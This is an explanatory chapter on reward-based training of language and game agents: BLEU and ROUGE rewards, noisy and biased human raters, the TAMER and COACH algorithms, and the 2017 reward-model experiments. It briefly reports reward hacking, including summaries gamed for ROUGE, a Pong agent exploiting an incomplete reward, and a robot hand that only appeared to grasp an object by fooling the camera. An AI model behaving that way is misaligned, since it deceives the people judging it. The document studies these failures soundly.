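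In the table, moving from the phrase-based system to the first neural one added 3.35 BLEU points and 0.59 rating points. If ratings kept rising at that rate, another 0.81 BLEU points would add about 0.14 to the rating, but it fell by 0.02. An effect of 0.14 could be too small to detect with 500 examples, so the first two explanations remain possible. Google's researchers were doubtful enough to leave reinforcement learning out of their experiments on the company's production data.

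In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017), people rated summaries of 100 news articles, with five raters for each summary. The model trained by reinforcement learning on ROUGE alone had the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores, which count shared single words and the longest shared sequence, but it wrote the least readable summaries. Training had raised the score as intended, so the weakness was in the score itself. Adding the next-word loss back in produced a mixed model with the best ratings for both readability and relevance.

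### Whether the reward mattered

Gains in BLEU were often small, and some researchers doubted that the optimizer was working at all. In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Wu, Tian and colleagues (2018) raised a strong Chinese-to-English system from 24.29 to 25.04 BLEU. They also found that a learned baseline made no difference. They suggested that a trained model concentrates its probability on a few translations, so its samples are similar and the baseline has little noise to remove.

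That concentration also means that the model rarely samples anything new. *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Choshen, Fox and colleagues, 2019) reports simulations of this with a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens. REINFORCE made the right token the most probable within 100,000 steps only if that token had started as the second most probable. When the paper's real translation model ranked the wrong token first, the right one ranked fourth or lower about half the time.

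Choshen and colleagues then replaced the reward with a constant 1 for every translation. Training with the real reward had raised BLEU from 30.31 to 30.73, and training with the constant reward raised it to 30.72. A constant reward makes the average gradient zero, but each update still reinforces whatever the model sampled, which is mostly output that was already probable. They suspect that the improvement came from making this output even more probable.

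Their result doesn't hold when the reward gives the model new information. Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, found that reinforcement learning on data the model had already trained on raised BLEU by at most about half a point. When they took a model trained on other material and adapted it to the TED talks, BLEU rose from 20.35 to 24.53 with an average-reward baseline, while constant rewards added at most 0.09. During this adaptation the model received only scores, not the reference translations, yet it achieved almost half the improvement of supervised training on the references.

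The MIXER experiments support the same conclusion. On summarization, each model did better than the other on the score it was trained on. The model trained on ROUGE-2 scored 16.22 on ROUGE-2 and 5.80 on BLEU, while the one trained on BLEU scored 15.1 and 9.32. Training on ROUGE-2 also pushed BLEU below the 8.16 of ordinary next-word training, probably because ROUGE-2 doesn't penalize surplus words. A decade later, *Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO* (2025) reports the same pattern in models that answer questions about speech, where training on one score gives the best result on that score, usually with worse results on the others.

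### Changing the score

In *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021) tried to improve the reward by replacing BLEU with BLEURT, a neural network trained to predict people's ratings of translations. BLEU scores fell in three of their four language pairs, with the largest drop in Japanese to English, from 28.81 to 20.75.

Human raters hardly noticed the eight-point drop in BLEU. In 50 Japanese-to-English examples, they preferred the new system's meaning in 26% and the old system's in 29%, and the rest were mostly ties. Across three language pairs, the new system won 23% of the comparisons on coverage (how much of the original content survived) and lost 17%. Shu and colleagues read this as a clear improvement, but with 150 examples in total it could easily be chance, so it is a weaker finding than the raters' indifference to the BLEU drop.

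BLEU still has some use. A score can be good at telling terrible texts from decent ones but unable to rank the decent ones, which is the harder task Google was using BLEU for. Shu and colleagues cite earlier work in which the agreement between automatic scores and human judgment dropped to zero or below when only the few best translation systems were compared.

BLEU can still be a good reward for less polished models. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) measured how often BLEU gave the higher score to the answer users preferred, across 889 pairs of chatbot answers. With five references written by other language models, BLEU matched the users' choice 74.2% of the time. Always choosing the longer answer matched it 65.1% of the time, and two large networks trained on human preferences matched it about 76 to 78% of the time.

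They then used BLEU to train a 7-billion-parameter model that had not yet learned to follow instructions. Its average score on four tests rose from 34.3 to 44.6, compared with 45.9 when one of the preference networks supplied the reward. Random rewards raised it only to 35.3, so the reward mattered here. A weaker starting model, Llama 3.1 8B, needed supervised training on 50,000 examples before it could handle chat requests, much as MIXER had needed pretraining.

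These results depended on the references. When a very small model wrote them, BLEU's agreement with users fell to 60.9%, worse than choosing the longer answer. BLEU and ROUGE therefore work only where a person or a capable model has already written a good answer. Kiegeland and Kreutzer think reinforcement learning is most useful in translation when no such text exists but a reward is still available, for instance from a user who can judge a translation without writing one.

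## What kind of reward a human judgment is

The score-function estimator works with any reward that gives each sampled text a number, gives better texts higher numbers on average, and can be collected often enough for the noise to cancel. BLEU scores take very little compute, but past a certain level of quality a higher score often doesn't mean a better text. Human judgments are much closer to what people mean by quality, but they are slow, expensive and inconsistent.

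### Judging without being able to perform

People can often recognize a good result that they couldn't produce or define. A reader who knows an article will immediately notice if a summary wrongly says the council sold the pool, even if they couldn't write a decent summary themselves. The estimator requires only the reader's verdict, so the reader doesn't have to explain it.

In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) made this argument for machines that are hard to control, such as simulated helicopters. Someone who can't fly a helicopter can still tell when it is flying badly. Their system, TAMER, has a person watch a program act and press one key to approve and another to disapprove. The program fits a model that predicts these signals from the situation and the action, and it always takes the action with the highest predicted approval. It doesn't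 update the model when no signal comes, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention.

Nine people trained TAMER to play Tetris, and by the third game it cleared 66 lines on average. The other learning programs in the paper's comparison cleared five or fewer by then. The best of them later reached hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games, so human feedback helped TAMER learn faster early on but didn't bring it to the level the best programs eventually reached.

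TAMER gets around the missing gradient by checking the predicted approval for every possible placement of the next piece, so it doesn't need the score-function estimator. This is practical because there are few placements, but there are too many possible fifty-token texts to check them all.

*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced the original simple model with a neural network that takes the screen of the Atari game Bowling as input. Nine trainers each played two games and then trained the program for 15 minutes, typically giving about 1,000 signals. Six of the nine programs played better than their trainers. The team tested only Bowling, which is a favorable case because aiming the ball is hard but counting the fallen pins is easy.

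### Careless readers and biased readers

Readers make mistakes, and the damage depends on whether the mistakes are random. Suppose again that the model is equally likely to write "close", "sell" or "keep" as the fifth word of the council summary, and that only "close" is correct. A careful reader rates "close" 1 and the other two 0. A careless reader also knows the right answer but presses the wrong button one time in five, whatever the summary. A biased reader likes good news and approves every summary in which the council keeps the pool, nine out of ten of those in which it closes the pool, and none in which it sells it.

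Each entry of the gradient is the word's probability times the difference between its average rating and the overall average:

| Reader | Average rating of "close", "sell", "keep" | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1, 0, 0 | (0.222, −0.111, −0.111) |
| Careless | 0.8, 0.2, 0.2 | (0.133, −0.067, −0.067) |
| Biased | 0.9, 0, 1 | (0.089, −0.211, 0.122) |

The careless reader's gradient points in exactly the right direction but is only 60% as long. In general, a reader who presses the wrong button with probability ν gives an average rating of

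ν + (1 − 2ν) · R

where R is the correct rating. Adding the same ν to every rating doesn't affect the gradient, so the only change is that the gradient shrinks by the factor 1 − 2ν. The ratings remain useful at any error rate below one half, but the program needs more of them. Here, with the average rating as the baseline, it needs five times as many for the same precision relative to the gradient's length.

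More ratings don't help with the biased reader, because they only make the estimate of the wrong gradient more precise. The updates push "keep" up the most, and with enough training the model would almost always write that the council voted to keep the pool.

Counting mistakes is a poor way to tell these two readers apart. Later in training, when the model writes "close" in 66.5% of its summaries and "keep" in only 9%, the biased reader is wrong 16% of the time and the careless one is still wrong 20% of the time. Both readers' ratings improve the model at first, because both make "sell" less likely. The biased reader's ratings eventually harm it, as "keep" slowly overtakes "close".

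### How often people agree

There is no answer key for which summary is better, so researchers can't measure error rates directly and instead measure how often people agree. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early OpenAI study, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked people to pick the best of four texts. The researchers agreed with each other only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Hired labelers matched the researchers' choices 38% of the time when judging how positive a text was and 46% of the time when judging summaries.

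Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues supervised their labelers much more closely for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). The researchers gave the labelers paid training, answered their questions in a shared chat room, sent them regular feedback and dismissed the weakest. The labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

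The raw figures from the two studies aren't comparable, because the later one asked people to choose between two summaries, where guessing is right half the time. A rough correction is to subtract the chance rate and divide by the largest possible improvement over chance:

| Who agreed with whom | Agreement | Chance | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019: researchers with each other | 60% | 25% | 47% |
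| 2019: labelers with researchers, positive texts | 38% | 25% | 17% |
| 2019: labelers with researchers, summaries | 46% | 25% | 28% |
| 2020: researchers with each other | 73% | 50% | 46% |
| 2020: labelers with researchers | 77% | 50% | 54% |

The researchers agreed at about the same rate in both studies, which suggests the judgments hadn't become much easier. The labelers improved a lot, most likely because of the closer supervision.

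Much of the remaining disagreement looks like carelessness. Labelers in the 2020 study agreed with each other 72% of the time, and taking the majority vote of three raised their agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Random errors would produce almost the same numbers. If everyone independently picked the better summary 83% of the time, any two people would agree 72% of the time, and a majority of three would match a researcher 78% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues also found that leaving out the labelers who agreed least with others didn't help, which is consistent with errors that mostly cancel.

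High agreement doesn't rule out a shared bias, though. In the three-word example, two careless readers would agree 68% of the time and two biased readers 94%. The biased readers would look more reliable, but their judgments would train a worse model. Ziegler and colleagues suspect some of their labelers shared such a bias, checking for copied sentences as a shortcut to judging accuracy.

Further training depends on comparisons between outputs of the same model, and people disagree about these the most. In the 2020 study, researchers agreed on about 80% of the easiest comparisons, between a model's summary and a human-written one, but on only about 65% when both summaries came from the same model after reinforcement learning. When they had discussed the comparisons, they agreed about 95% of the time. This suggests that many disagreements were oversights, although people can also talk each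 other into an answer.

Some disagreements are differences in taste. Suppose 60% of readers approve only of summaries that give the council's reason, and 40% approve only of summaries that leave it out. The average ratings are then 0.6 and 0.4, the same averages that a single careless reader with a 40% error rate would give to a right and a wrong summary. The estimator cannot distinguish the two cases, so with enough training the model would always include the reason, and the minority would never get a summary they approve of.

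### The price of a rating

The training runs of Ziegler and colleagues used 2 million episodes, each with a text that needed a reward. At four seconds per rating, one person would need about 2,200 hours, or more than a year of 40-hour weeks, and someone who had to read an article first would probably need longer. The program updated the summarization model after every 512 texts, so it would also have to wait 34 minutes each time for a single reader to rate them. The researchers instead collected 60,000 human choices for summarization and used them to train a network that supplied the rewards.

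In games, a rating can also arrive too late. People need at least 0.2 seconds to react, and a fast game has changed by then. Knox and Stone therefore spread each rating over the recent actions, in proportion to the probability that the trainer meant each one. The people who trained Deep TAMER in a bowling game tended to wait until the pins fell, 2 to 4 seconds after the throw. At 20 actions per second, their ratings came up to 80 actions late. A version that assumed quicker reactions learned less well.

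A reader who rates a finished summary doesn't have this problem, because the text stays where it is. But their rating covers all thirteen words at once, whereas a game trainer can praise a single throw.

### Standards that move with the learner

The same rating may also mean different things at different times. Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as the learner improves, which would make their approval a "moving target", but hadn't tested this.

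In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) used a virtual dog to test whether people's feedback depends on how the learner has been behaving. Online participants had to teach the dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones, rating each step from −50 (punishment) to 50 (praise). The researchers had scripted the dog's behavior. In its first two walks, a "bad" dog crossed the green squares, an "alright" dog took a detour, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted path. On the third walk, every dog took the detour.

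All three dogs took the same first step on that third walk. On average, participants praised it if the dog had been bad (9.8) and disapproved of it if the dog had been alright (−18.3) or good (−10.8). The last two averages don't differ reliably.

MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that human feedback resembles what reinforcement learning calls an advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q is the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s, and V is the total reward to expect from the learner's current behavior. Suppose crossing the green squares is worth 0, the detour 5 and the shortest path 10. The detour has an advantage, Q − V, of 5 for a dog that always crosses the green squares and −5 for a dog that always takes the shortest path. Praise also fades as the dog learns, because once it always takes the shortest path, the advantage of doing so is 10 − 10 = 0.

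The advantage is also what remains of the reward after subtracting a good baseline. Their algorithm, COACH, therefore puts the person's signal f directly into the score-function estimator:

change in parameters = step size · f · ∇log π(a | s)

The trainer supplies the reward and the baseline in a single number.

The dog experiment only partly supports this theory. A dog that repeats its usual detour has an advantage of zero, yet participants gave it −18.3. They seem to have judged the dog against both its past behavior and the behavior they wanted.

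The theory explains a failure of TAMER. The researchers trained a small robot to stay still when it saw a ball, using a rapid series of rewards that added up to a large number. They then trained it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When the robot saw both objects, it correctly stayed still, and the trainer rewarded it once. The robot then drove forward, because TAMER had treated the small reward as a new, lower estimate of how good staying was. In COACH, by contrast, any positive signal makes the action more probable.

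COACH learned all five behaviors the team tried on the robot, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned only the three simpler ones and tended to forget them. One of the researchers did the training, so this is a demonstration rather than a controlled comparison.

This kind of shift in the reader's standard is mostly harmless to the score-function estimator. If the reader marks every summary two points lower in the second month, the average gradient stays the same, provided the program uses each rating right away. But a program that pooled ratings from both months would treat the newer summaries as worse than equally good older ones.

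Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) replied in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that COACH has its own weakness. Many reinforcement learning problems count later rewards for less, multiplying them by a discount factor γ for each step of delay. In one example, going left eventually earns about 14 and going right quickly earns about 10, so right is the better choice when γ is below 0.6. COACH ignores γ in its updates and can still learn to go left if the trainer's signals are plain rewards.

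Their corrected version provably converges whether the trainer gives rewards, advantages or simple marks for right and wrong actions, as long as the trainer is consistent. The correction makes little difference for language models, since both OpenAI studies set γ to 1. Shah and colleagues note that TAMER was meant to cope with shifting feedback by continually updating its model. It performed poorly with advantages in their simulation but had done well with them in an earlier one.

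The dispute may have no general answer. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) points out that the kind of feedback people give varies with the task, the trainer and the instructions, and that an algorithm's success depends on whether it interprets the feedback correctly. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) still lists the relationship between how fast a reward changes and how stably a program learns as unresolved.

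Direct human feedback can also conflict with the sampling that the estimator relies on. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) extended COACH to neural networks and trained agents on Minecraft tasks in 10 to 15 minutes. In theory the agent should sample its actions from its policy, but a trainer can't easily judge an agent that keeps mixing different actions. The team therefore had it always take the most probable action, which gave up the theoretical guarantee.

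### What a comparison reveals

Asking which of two summaries is better avoids much of this trouble, because the reader judges both at the same time and by the same standard. Ziegler and colleagues first asked people for absolute scores and found that they struggled to make fine distinctions consistently. In artificial tests, comparisons were almost as useful as scores. To check whether their labelers' preferences drifted, Stiennon and colleagues repeatedly had them compare one model's summaries with human-written ones, and the results stayed fairly constant.

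A comparison can serve directly as a reward. Suppose the model writes two summaries. The better one gets 1 and the worse one gets −1, or both get 0 if they are equally good. In the three-word example, the average update for each summary is the true gradient, (2/9, −1/9, −1/9), because the other summary acts as the baseline. When quality has more than two levels, this method rewards a summary for how often it beats the model's other summaries, but not for how much better it is.

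Researchers in optimization have studied how much one can learn from comparisons alone. Imagine adjusting a photograph with d sliders for a client who will only say which of two versions they prefer. The program moves all the sliders by a small step δ in a random direction u and asks whether the new version is better. *Preference-based optimization from noisy pairwise comparisons* (2025) builds its gradient estimate from the answer. Up to a constant factor, the estimate is

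sign(f(x + δu) − f(x)) · u

where x is the current setting of the sliders and f, in this example, is the client's satisfaction. The sign is 1 if the new version is better and −1 if it is worse, so the estimate always points towards the preferred version.

With two sliders, a very small step and a client who never errs, the average of this estimate over all directions points exactly along the gradient. The average has length 2/π, or about 0.64, however steeply satisfaction rises, so the comparisons give the gradient's direction but not its size. According to *Function-free Optimization via Comparison Oracles* (2026), about d · log(d/ε) error-free comparisons are enough to find the direction with an error of at most ε. The client needs only consistent preferences, not a numerical satisfaction level.

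Random errors can restore the missing information about steepness. If the client picks the better version 95% of the time when the difference is large and 55% when it is small, how often they pick it shows how large the difference is. The Bradley-Terry model, which the 2017 experiments used, assumes a specific formula for this relationship. *First-Order Information from Noisy Comparison Oracles* (Chen, Scheinberg and Xiong, 2026) proves that noisy comparisons provide a fixed positive multiple of the gradient, so steeper slopes give larger estimates.

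Their method needs a large number of comparisons, on the order of d²/ε⁴ for an error of ε under the basic smoothness assumption. Halving the error therefore takes 16 times as many comparisons, and they prove that no method based on comparisons can improve on this growth rate. The number of comparisons also depends on how sensitive the client is to small differences. *Dueling Convex Optimization with General Preferences* (2022) describes a method that gets within ε of the best possible value in about 1/ε⁴ᵖ comparisons, where a higher p means that small differences affect choices less. With this method, halving the error takes 16 times as many comparisons if p is 1 and 256 times as many if p is 2.

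An older method, Dueling Bandit Gradient Descent, which Yue and Joachims introduced in 2009, compares the current version with a random variation and moves towards the variation if it wins. *Online Convex Optimization with Dueling Feedback* (2026) gives a guarantee that over T rounds, the method's total shortfall compared with always using the best version grows at most in proportion to T^(3/4). Making the guaranteed average shortfall per round ten times smaller therefore takes 10,000 times as many rounds.

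When answers are noisy, the number of comparisons needed grows with the square of d, the number of parameters, so people could not tune a language model's billions of parameters directly. In RLHF, people compare texts instead, and backpropagation adjusts the parameters.

Researchers can also get more information from each judgment. A comparison of two texts gives at most 1 bit, a choice of the best of four gives at most 2, and a complete ranking of four gives at most about 4.6. *Zeroth-Order Optimization Meets Human Feedback* (2023) uses such rankings to estimate a direction of improvement, and applies the method with people's rankings to improve pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion. *Faster Convergence with Multiway Preferences* (2023) shows that asking for m separate comparisons at each step, with m no larger than d, speeds up learning by a factor of about m. The speedup holds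 even if some answers are randomly wrong, as long as fewer than half are. Ziegler and colleagues showed their labelers four texts at a time for the more practical reason that a person then has to read the prompt only once for all four.

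## The 2017 experiments: a learned stand-in for the human

A program that learns an Atari game from scratch may need hundreds of hours of play, and the score-function estimator needs a reward for all of it. That is too much for people to watch and judge. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked people to compare examples from a small sample of the program's behavior and trained a neural network, called a reward model, to predict their choices. The reward model then scored the rest. The researchers, from OpenAI and DeepMind, wanted a way to give AI systems goals that nobody can write down as a formula.

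### Three processes running side by side

The system consists of three processes that run at the same time:

1. The agent, meaning the policy acting in a game or simulation, plays. The reward model gives every step a predicted reward, and a policy gradient method trains the agent to increase the total.
2. The program cuts clips of one to two seconds from the recorded play and shows a person two of them. The person picks the better one or answers "tie" or "can't tell".
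3. The program trains the reward model to fit the person's choices.

As the agent improves, people see clips of its new behavior, and their answers update the reward model that the agent is learning from.

At first the agent acted at random. In the Atari experiments, people or a simulated judge compared 500 pairs of clips of this random play, and the program trained the reward model on the answers before the agent began learning. Otherwise the agent might have learned a bad habit from an untrained model's meaningless rewards and never lost it. Comparisons then became less frequent. In the robot experiments, the rate had halved by the time the agent had taken 2 million steps.

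Christiano and colleagues trained the agent with A2C for the games and TRPO for the robots. Both methods add a learned baseline to the score-function estimator, and TRPO also limits how far a single update can move the policy. The team preferred policy gradient methods because the reward model keeps changing during training, and these methods had already worked well with changing rewards.

### From choices to rewards

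A person's choice covers a whole clip, but the agent gets a reward at every step. The reward model therefore predicts a reward for each step, and the program adds these up to get a total for each clip, S₁ and S₂. The Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, turns the totals into the probability that the person prefers the first clip:

P(1 over 2) = e^S₁ / (e^S₁ + e^S₂)

This is the softmax function with two options. If the totals are 2 and 1, the probability is 0.731. Totals of 12 and 11 give the same result, because only the difference matters. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, and a difference of 1 in total reward corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

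The reward model's parameters are then adjusted by backpropagation to reduce the cross-entropy loss

loss = −Σ [μ₁ · log P(1 over 2) + μ₂ · log P(2 over 1)]

where the sum runs over all the comparisons. If the person chose the first clip, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. For a tie, both are one half, and the program discards every "can't tell". With totals of 2 and 1, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose the first clip and 1.31 if they chose the second. In the first case, the loss falls at a rate of 0.269 as S₁ rises and at the same rate as S₂ falls. That rate is 1 − 0.731, so the more confident a correct prediction already is, the less it changes.

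This is ordinary supervised training. The person's choice is a target, like the journalist's word in the council summary, and the computer can predict a judgment without differentiating it.

The reward model learns from people's choices between clips, without labels for the moments that decided them. Suppose people usually prefer Pong clips in which the ball gets past the opponent, whatever else happens. The easiest way to fit these choices is to give that moment a high reward. The reward model thus does some of the credit assignment, and the agent no longer has to infer from a single rating which of 25 steps led to it.

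Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. For totals of 2 and 1, this changes the probability to

0.9 · 0.731 + 0.1 · 0.5 = 0.708

The correction is small here but large when one clip is much better. When the totals differ by 10, the original formula gives the worse clip a 1 in 22,000 chance of being chosen. If the person chooses it by hitting the wrong key, the loss is 10, and the mistake shifts the totals almost as strongly as any single judgment can. With the correction, the worse clip always has at least a 5% chance of being chosen, so the same mistake produces a loss of 3 and shifts the totals less than a thousandth as strongly.

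### Three networks and the questions they disagree on

In most of the experiments, the reward model averaged the outputs of three networks. Each network trained on its own random sample of the comparisons, with about 37% held out to check for overfitting (memorizing the training examples instead of learning the pattern behind them). The program adjusted a penalty on large parameters to keep the loss on the held-out comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss.

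The program also used the three networks to choose which pairs of clips to show people. It drew ten times as many pairs as it needed and kept those on which the networks' predictions varied most. If the networks predict a 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 chance that a person will prefer the first clip, the person's answer will show that at least one of them is badly off. If all three predict 0.9, they will probably learn little from the answer. Christiano and colleagues call this method crude, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

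The comparisons don't determine the zero point of the reward, as the totals of 12 and 11 showed. A reward model could fit them perfectly and still add 10 to every step, which would create the same noise as a reader who adds 10 to every rating. The program therefore shifted the predicted rewards so they averaged zero. It also rescaled them to a fixed spread, so the size of the agent's updates didn't depend on the reward model's arbitrary scale.

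### Simulated robots and Atari games

The team first tested the method on tasks that already had a score, which they hid from the agent and used only to measure its progress. They blacked out the score display in the games. They also let a robot's episode continue after it fell over, because ending the episode could by itself teach the agent that falling matters.

Most of the judges were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They received a one- or two-sentence description of each task and took 3 to 5 seconds per comparison. They had to play each game for five minutes before judging it. For comparison, the team also ran the method with a simulated judge that always chose the clip with the higher true score.

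On eight simulated robot tasks, such as making a one-legged robot hop forward, agents trained with 700 comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. With 1,400 simulated comparisons, they did slightly better. Christiano and colleagues suspect this was because the reward model rewarded any behavior that usually led to a high score, which gave the agent useful feedback earlier. Depending on the task, a human comparison was anywhere from half as useful as a simulated one to equally useful. But for a four-legged robot called Ant, human comparisons worked clearly better, apparently because the human judges were told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

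The results from human feedback are less certain than the others. Each comes from a single training run, while the others are averages of three or five runs, and one of the researchers judged two of the eight robot tasks. The instructions also nearly stated the reward. For one robot, the stated goal was to move to the right as fast as possible. The robot experiments therefore show that comparisons can convey a goal that someone has already defined, which is an easier test than learning from people's own opinions.

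Results on the seven Atari games were mixed. With simulated comparisons, the agents matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong, got near it more slowly on Seaquest and Qbert, and improved a lot on Space Invaders and Breakout but never caught up. On most games, 5,500 human comparisons worked as well as the same number of simulated ones or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer simulated ones. The team's possible explanations include the contractors' mistakes, disagreements between them and the uneven pace at which they worked.

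Qbert was the clearest failure. With human feedback, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) wrote in *Learning through human feedback*, their blog post on the project, that the method didn't work at all on Qbert and Breakout. But the paper reports learning on Breakout with simulated comparisons, so the post may refer to the results with human comparisons.

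The clearest success was Enduro, a racing game in which the player scores by passing other cars. An agent that steers at random hardly ever passes one, so it can learn almost nothing from the true score. The human judges also preferred clips in which the agent was getting closer to passing a car, and the agent trained on their judgments beat one trained on the true score with the same kind of algorithm. DQN, a different algorithm, did about as well as the human-trained agent when it was trained on the true score. The human judges therefore helped by making the game easier to explore.

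The simulated judge in these experiments never made a mistake. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, later rebuilt the method with a newer policy gradient algorithm and tested it on walking robots and robot arms, using simulated judges with various human weaknesses. The method worked fairly well when the judge's answers were correct but often poorly when 10% of them were wrong. Their formula leaves out the original's allowance for random answers, so the original system may handle mistakes better.

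On a difficult task with a four-legged robot, the agent learned more from imperfect judges who could declare a tie or skip a pair than from a judge who always had to choose and was always right. This supports the 2017 decision to include "tie" and "can't tell" buttons. Lee and colleagues also tested PEBBLE, a later method that rescores old experience with the latest reward model and reuses it. PEBBLE did better than the rebuilt 2017 method on most tasks.

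### A backflip in 900 comparisons

The method's main purpose is to teach behavior that has no score. In the best-known example, one of the researchers compared 900 pairs of clips in less than an hour, and the one-legged robot learned to flip backwards, land upright and do it again.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the robot practiced for about 70 hours of simulated time. The 900 comparisons provided roughly 900 bits of information about the goal, and the reward model used them to compute a reward for every step of those 70 hours. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula for the backflip by hand. It multiplies the speed of the backward roll by a factor that depends on the robot's height and two other quantities. The formula produced a working backflip, but OpenAI found it much less elegant than the one trained from comparisons.

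The team taught two more behaviors in this way. A simulated two-legged robot learned to move forward on one leg after 800 comparisons. In Enduro, an agent learned from about 1,300 comparisons to stay level with other cars instead of passing them, although changes in the background confused it. The researchers gave all the feedback for these three behaviors themselves. None of the three had a score, so the only evidence of success is the videos.

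### When all the questions come first

To find out which components mattered, Christiano and colleagues removed them one at a time and trained new agents with simulated comparisons. The most striking failures came when they collected all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout.

In Pong, each player tries to hit the ball past the other. Some agents trained on early feedback learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so they hit the ball back and forth in the same pattern forever. Christiano and colleagues explain that a reward model trained on early play captures only part of the true reward. If the model assigns −1 to losing a point but 0 to winning one, an endless rally earns the highest possible total, and the agent has no incentive to score.

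Leike and colleagues describe a related problem. As the agent explores, it reaches situations that nobody has judged, and the reward model has to extrapolate. If it overestimates the reward, training pushes the agent towards those situations. If people keep giving feedback, they see the strange behavior and mark it down.

This only works if people can see what is wrong. OpenAI describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but instead moved between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. More comparisons from the same camera would have reinforced this behavior. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the judges estimate depth.

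The team also tested whether the reward model learned better from comparisons or from scores. For the scores, the simulated judge gave the exact total reward of each clip, and the model learned to predict it. On the robot tasks, this worked much worse than learning from comparisons, even though an exact total contains more information, probably because the rewards varied widely in size and were therefore hard to predict. On Atari, where the program had cut all rewards down to a narrow range, neither method was consistently better.

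Comparing single frames instead of clips also worked much worse on the robot tasks, because the reward model learned less from each comparison. With longer clips, it learns more per comparison but less per second of video. People need a moment to understand any clip, however short, and beyond a certain length their judging time grows in proportion to the length of the clip. The team aimed for the shortest clips in that proportional range.

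### What the feedback cost

An Atari agent trained for 50 million steps, which would take a person about 926 hours to watch at normal speed. The 5,500 pairs of clips that people judged contain about five hours of video, or 0.55% of the total.

Christiano and colleagues estimate that one day of training on a rented computer cost about $25. Five thousand comparisons took about five hours and cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. They conclude that reducing the number of comparisons further would bring diminishing returns. Even if the comparisons had been free, the total cost would have fallen only from $61 to $25.

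The labor cost depends on the task. Anyone can learn to see who is winning at Pong in five minutes, but the cost is far higher than $36 if a comparison requires reading two long texts or the judge has to be a doctor.

### Where the gradient still stops

The reward model is a neural network, so a computer can differentiate it. The 2017 agents still learned through sampling, because of what lies between the agent and the reward model:

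policy → action → game → next screen → reward model → reward

Backpropagation can work back from the predicted reward to the screen, and might show that the predicted reward would rise if a certain pixel were brighter. It can't show which joystick movement would brighten the pixel, because the game returns only the next screen and no derivatives. The agent also draws its action at random from a short list of joystick movements, which is a second barrier to backpropagation.

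The simulated robots have continuous actions, so a pathwise gradient could pass through the random sampling of actions. It would then also need the derivatives of the physics simulator, but the training program used the simulator only to find out what happened next. In both sets of experiments, therefore, the agent used only the reward model's scores, and the reward model's derivatives were used only to train the reward model.

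A person could judge a few thousand clips, while the reward model could score all 50 million steps, which gave the noisy score-function estimator far more scores to average over. But more scores can't correct a reward model that wrongly rewards a Pong rally, just as more ratings couldn't correct the biased reader.

### The older idea of learning from preferences

Most of the loop existed by 2011, though histories of RLHF often begin with the 2017 experiments. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, published that year, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag described a robot that performs a task, an expert who ranks the attempt against earlier ones, and a program that fits a score to the rankings. The robot then uses this score to find a better attempt to show the expert. They wanted to train swarms of small robots, where even an expert may not know how a single robot should behave. In a simulated maze,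 with a program in the expert's role, the robot reached its goal after 39 demonstrations on average, compared with 140 without the learned score.

They also faced the missing gradient problem, and ruled out gradient methods because their score depended on the robot's behavior and was not a function of its parameters. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) added in the follow-up, *APRIL*, that a tiny change in the parameters can change the behavior completely, for example by making a robot turn left instead of right at an obstacle. The 2011 policies were deterministic, so there were no action probabilities to differentiate. The program instead tried random changes to the parameters and kept the best. The 2017 agents sampled their actions, so a policy gradient could train them.

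*APRIL* also introduced a better way to choose which attempt to show the expert next. On two standard test problems, getting an underpowered car up a hill and setting drug doses for a simulated cancer patient, it needed about 15 rankings to match a method that started from an expert's demonstration.

Comparing short clips was also an existing idea. In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli showed a simulated expert two short clips at a time, picking pairs on which plausible policies disagreed. They also tried a slower method that picked the pairs most likely to change the program's beliefs. On the car problem, the program learned as much from 50 of these questions as from more than 500 random ones. They assumed that the expert had a target policy in mind, and their program inferred that policy directly from the answers,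 without reinforcement learning.

Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues provided a formal framework in *Preference-based reinforcement learning* (2012). They argued that numerical rewards are often unavailable, or that researchers make them up because the algorithms require numbers. Their method ranks the actions available in a situation. Wilson and colleagues objected that an earlier version relied on a known reward function and did not interact with an expert.

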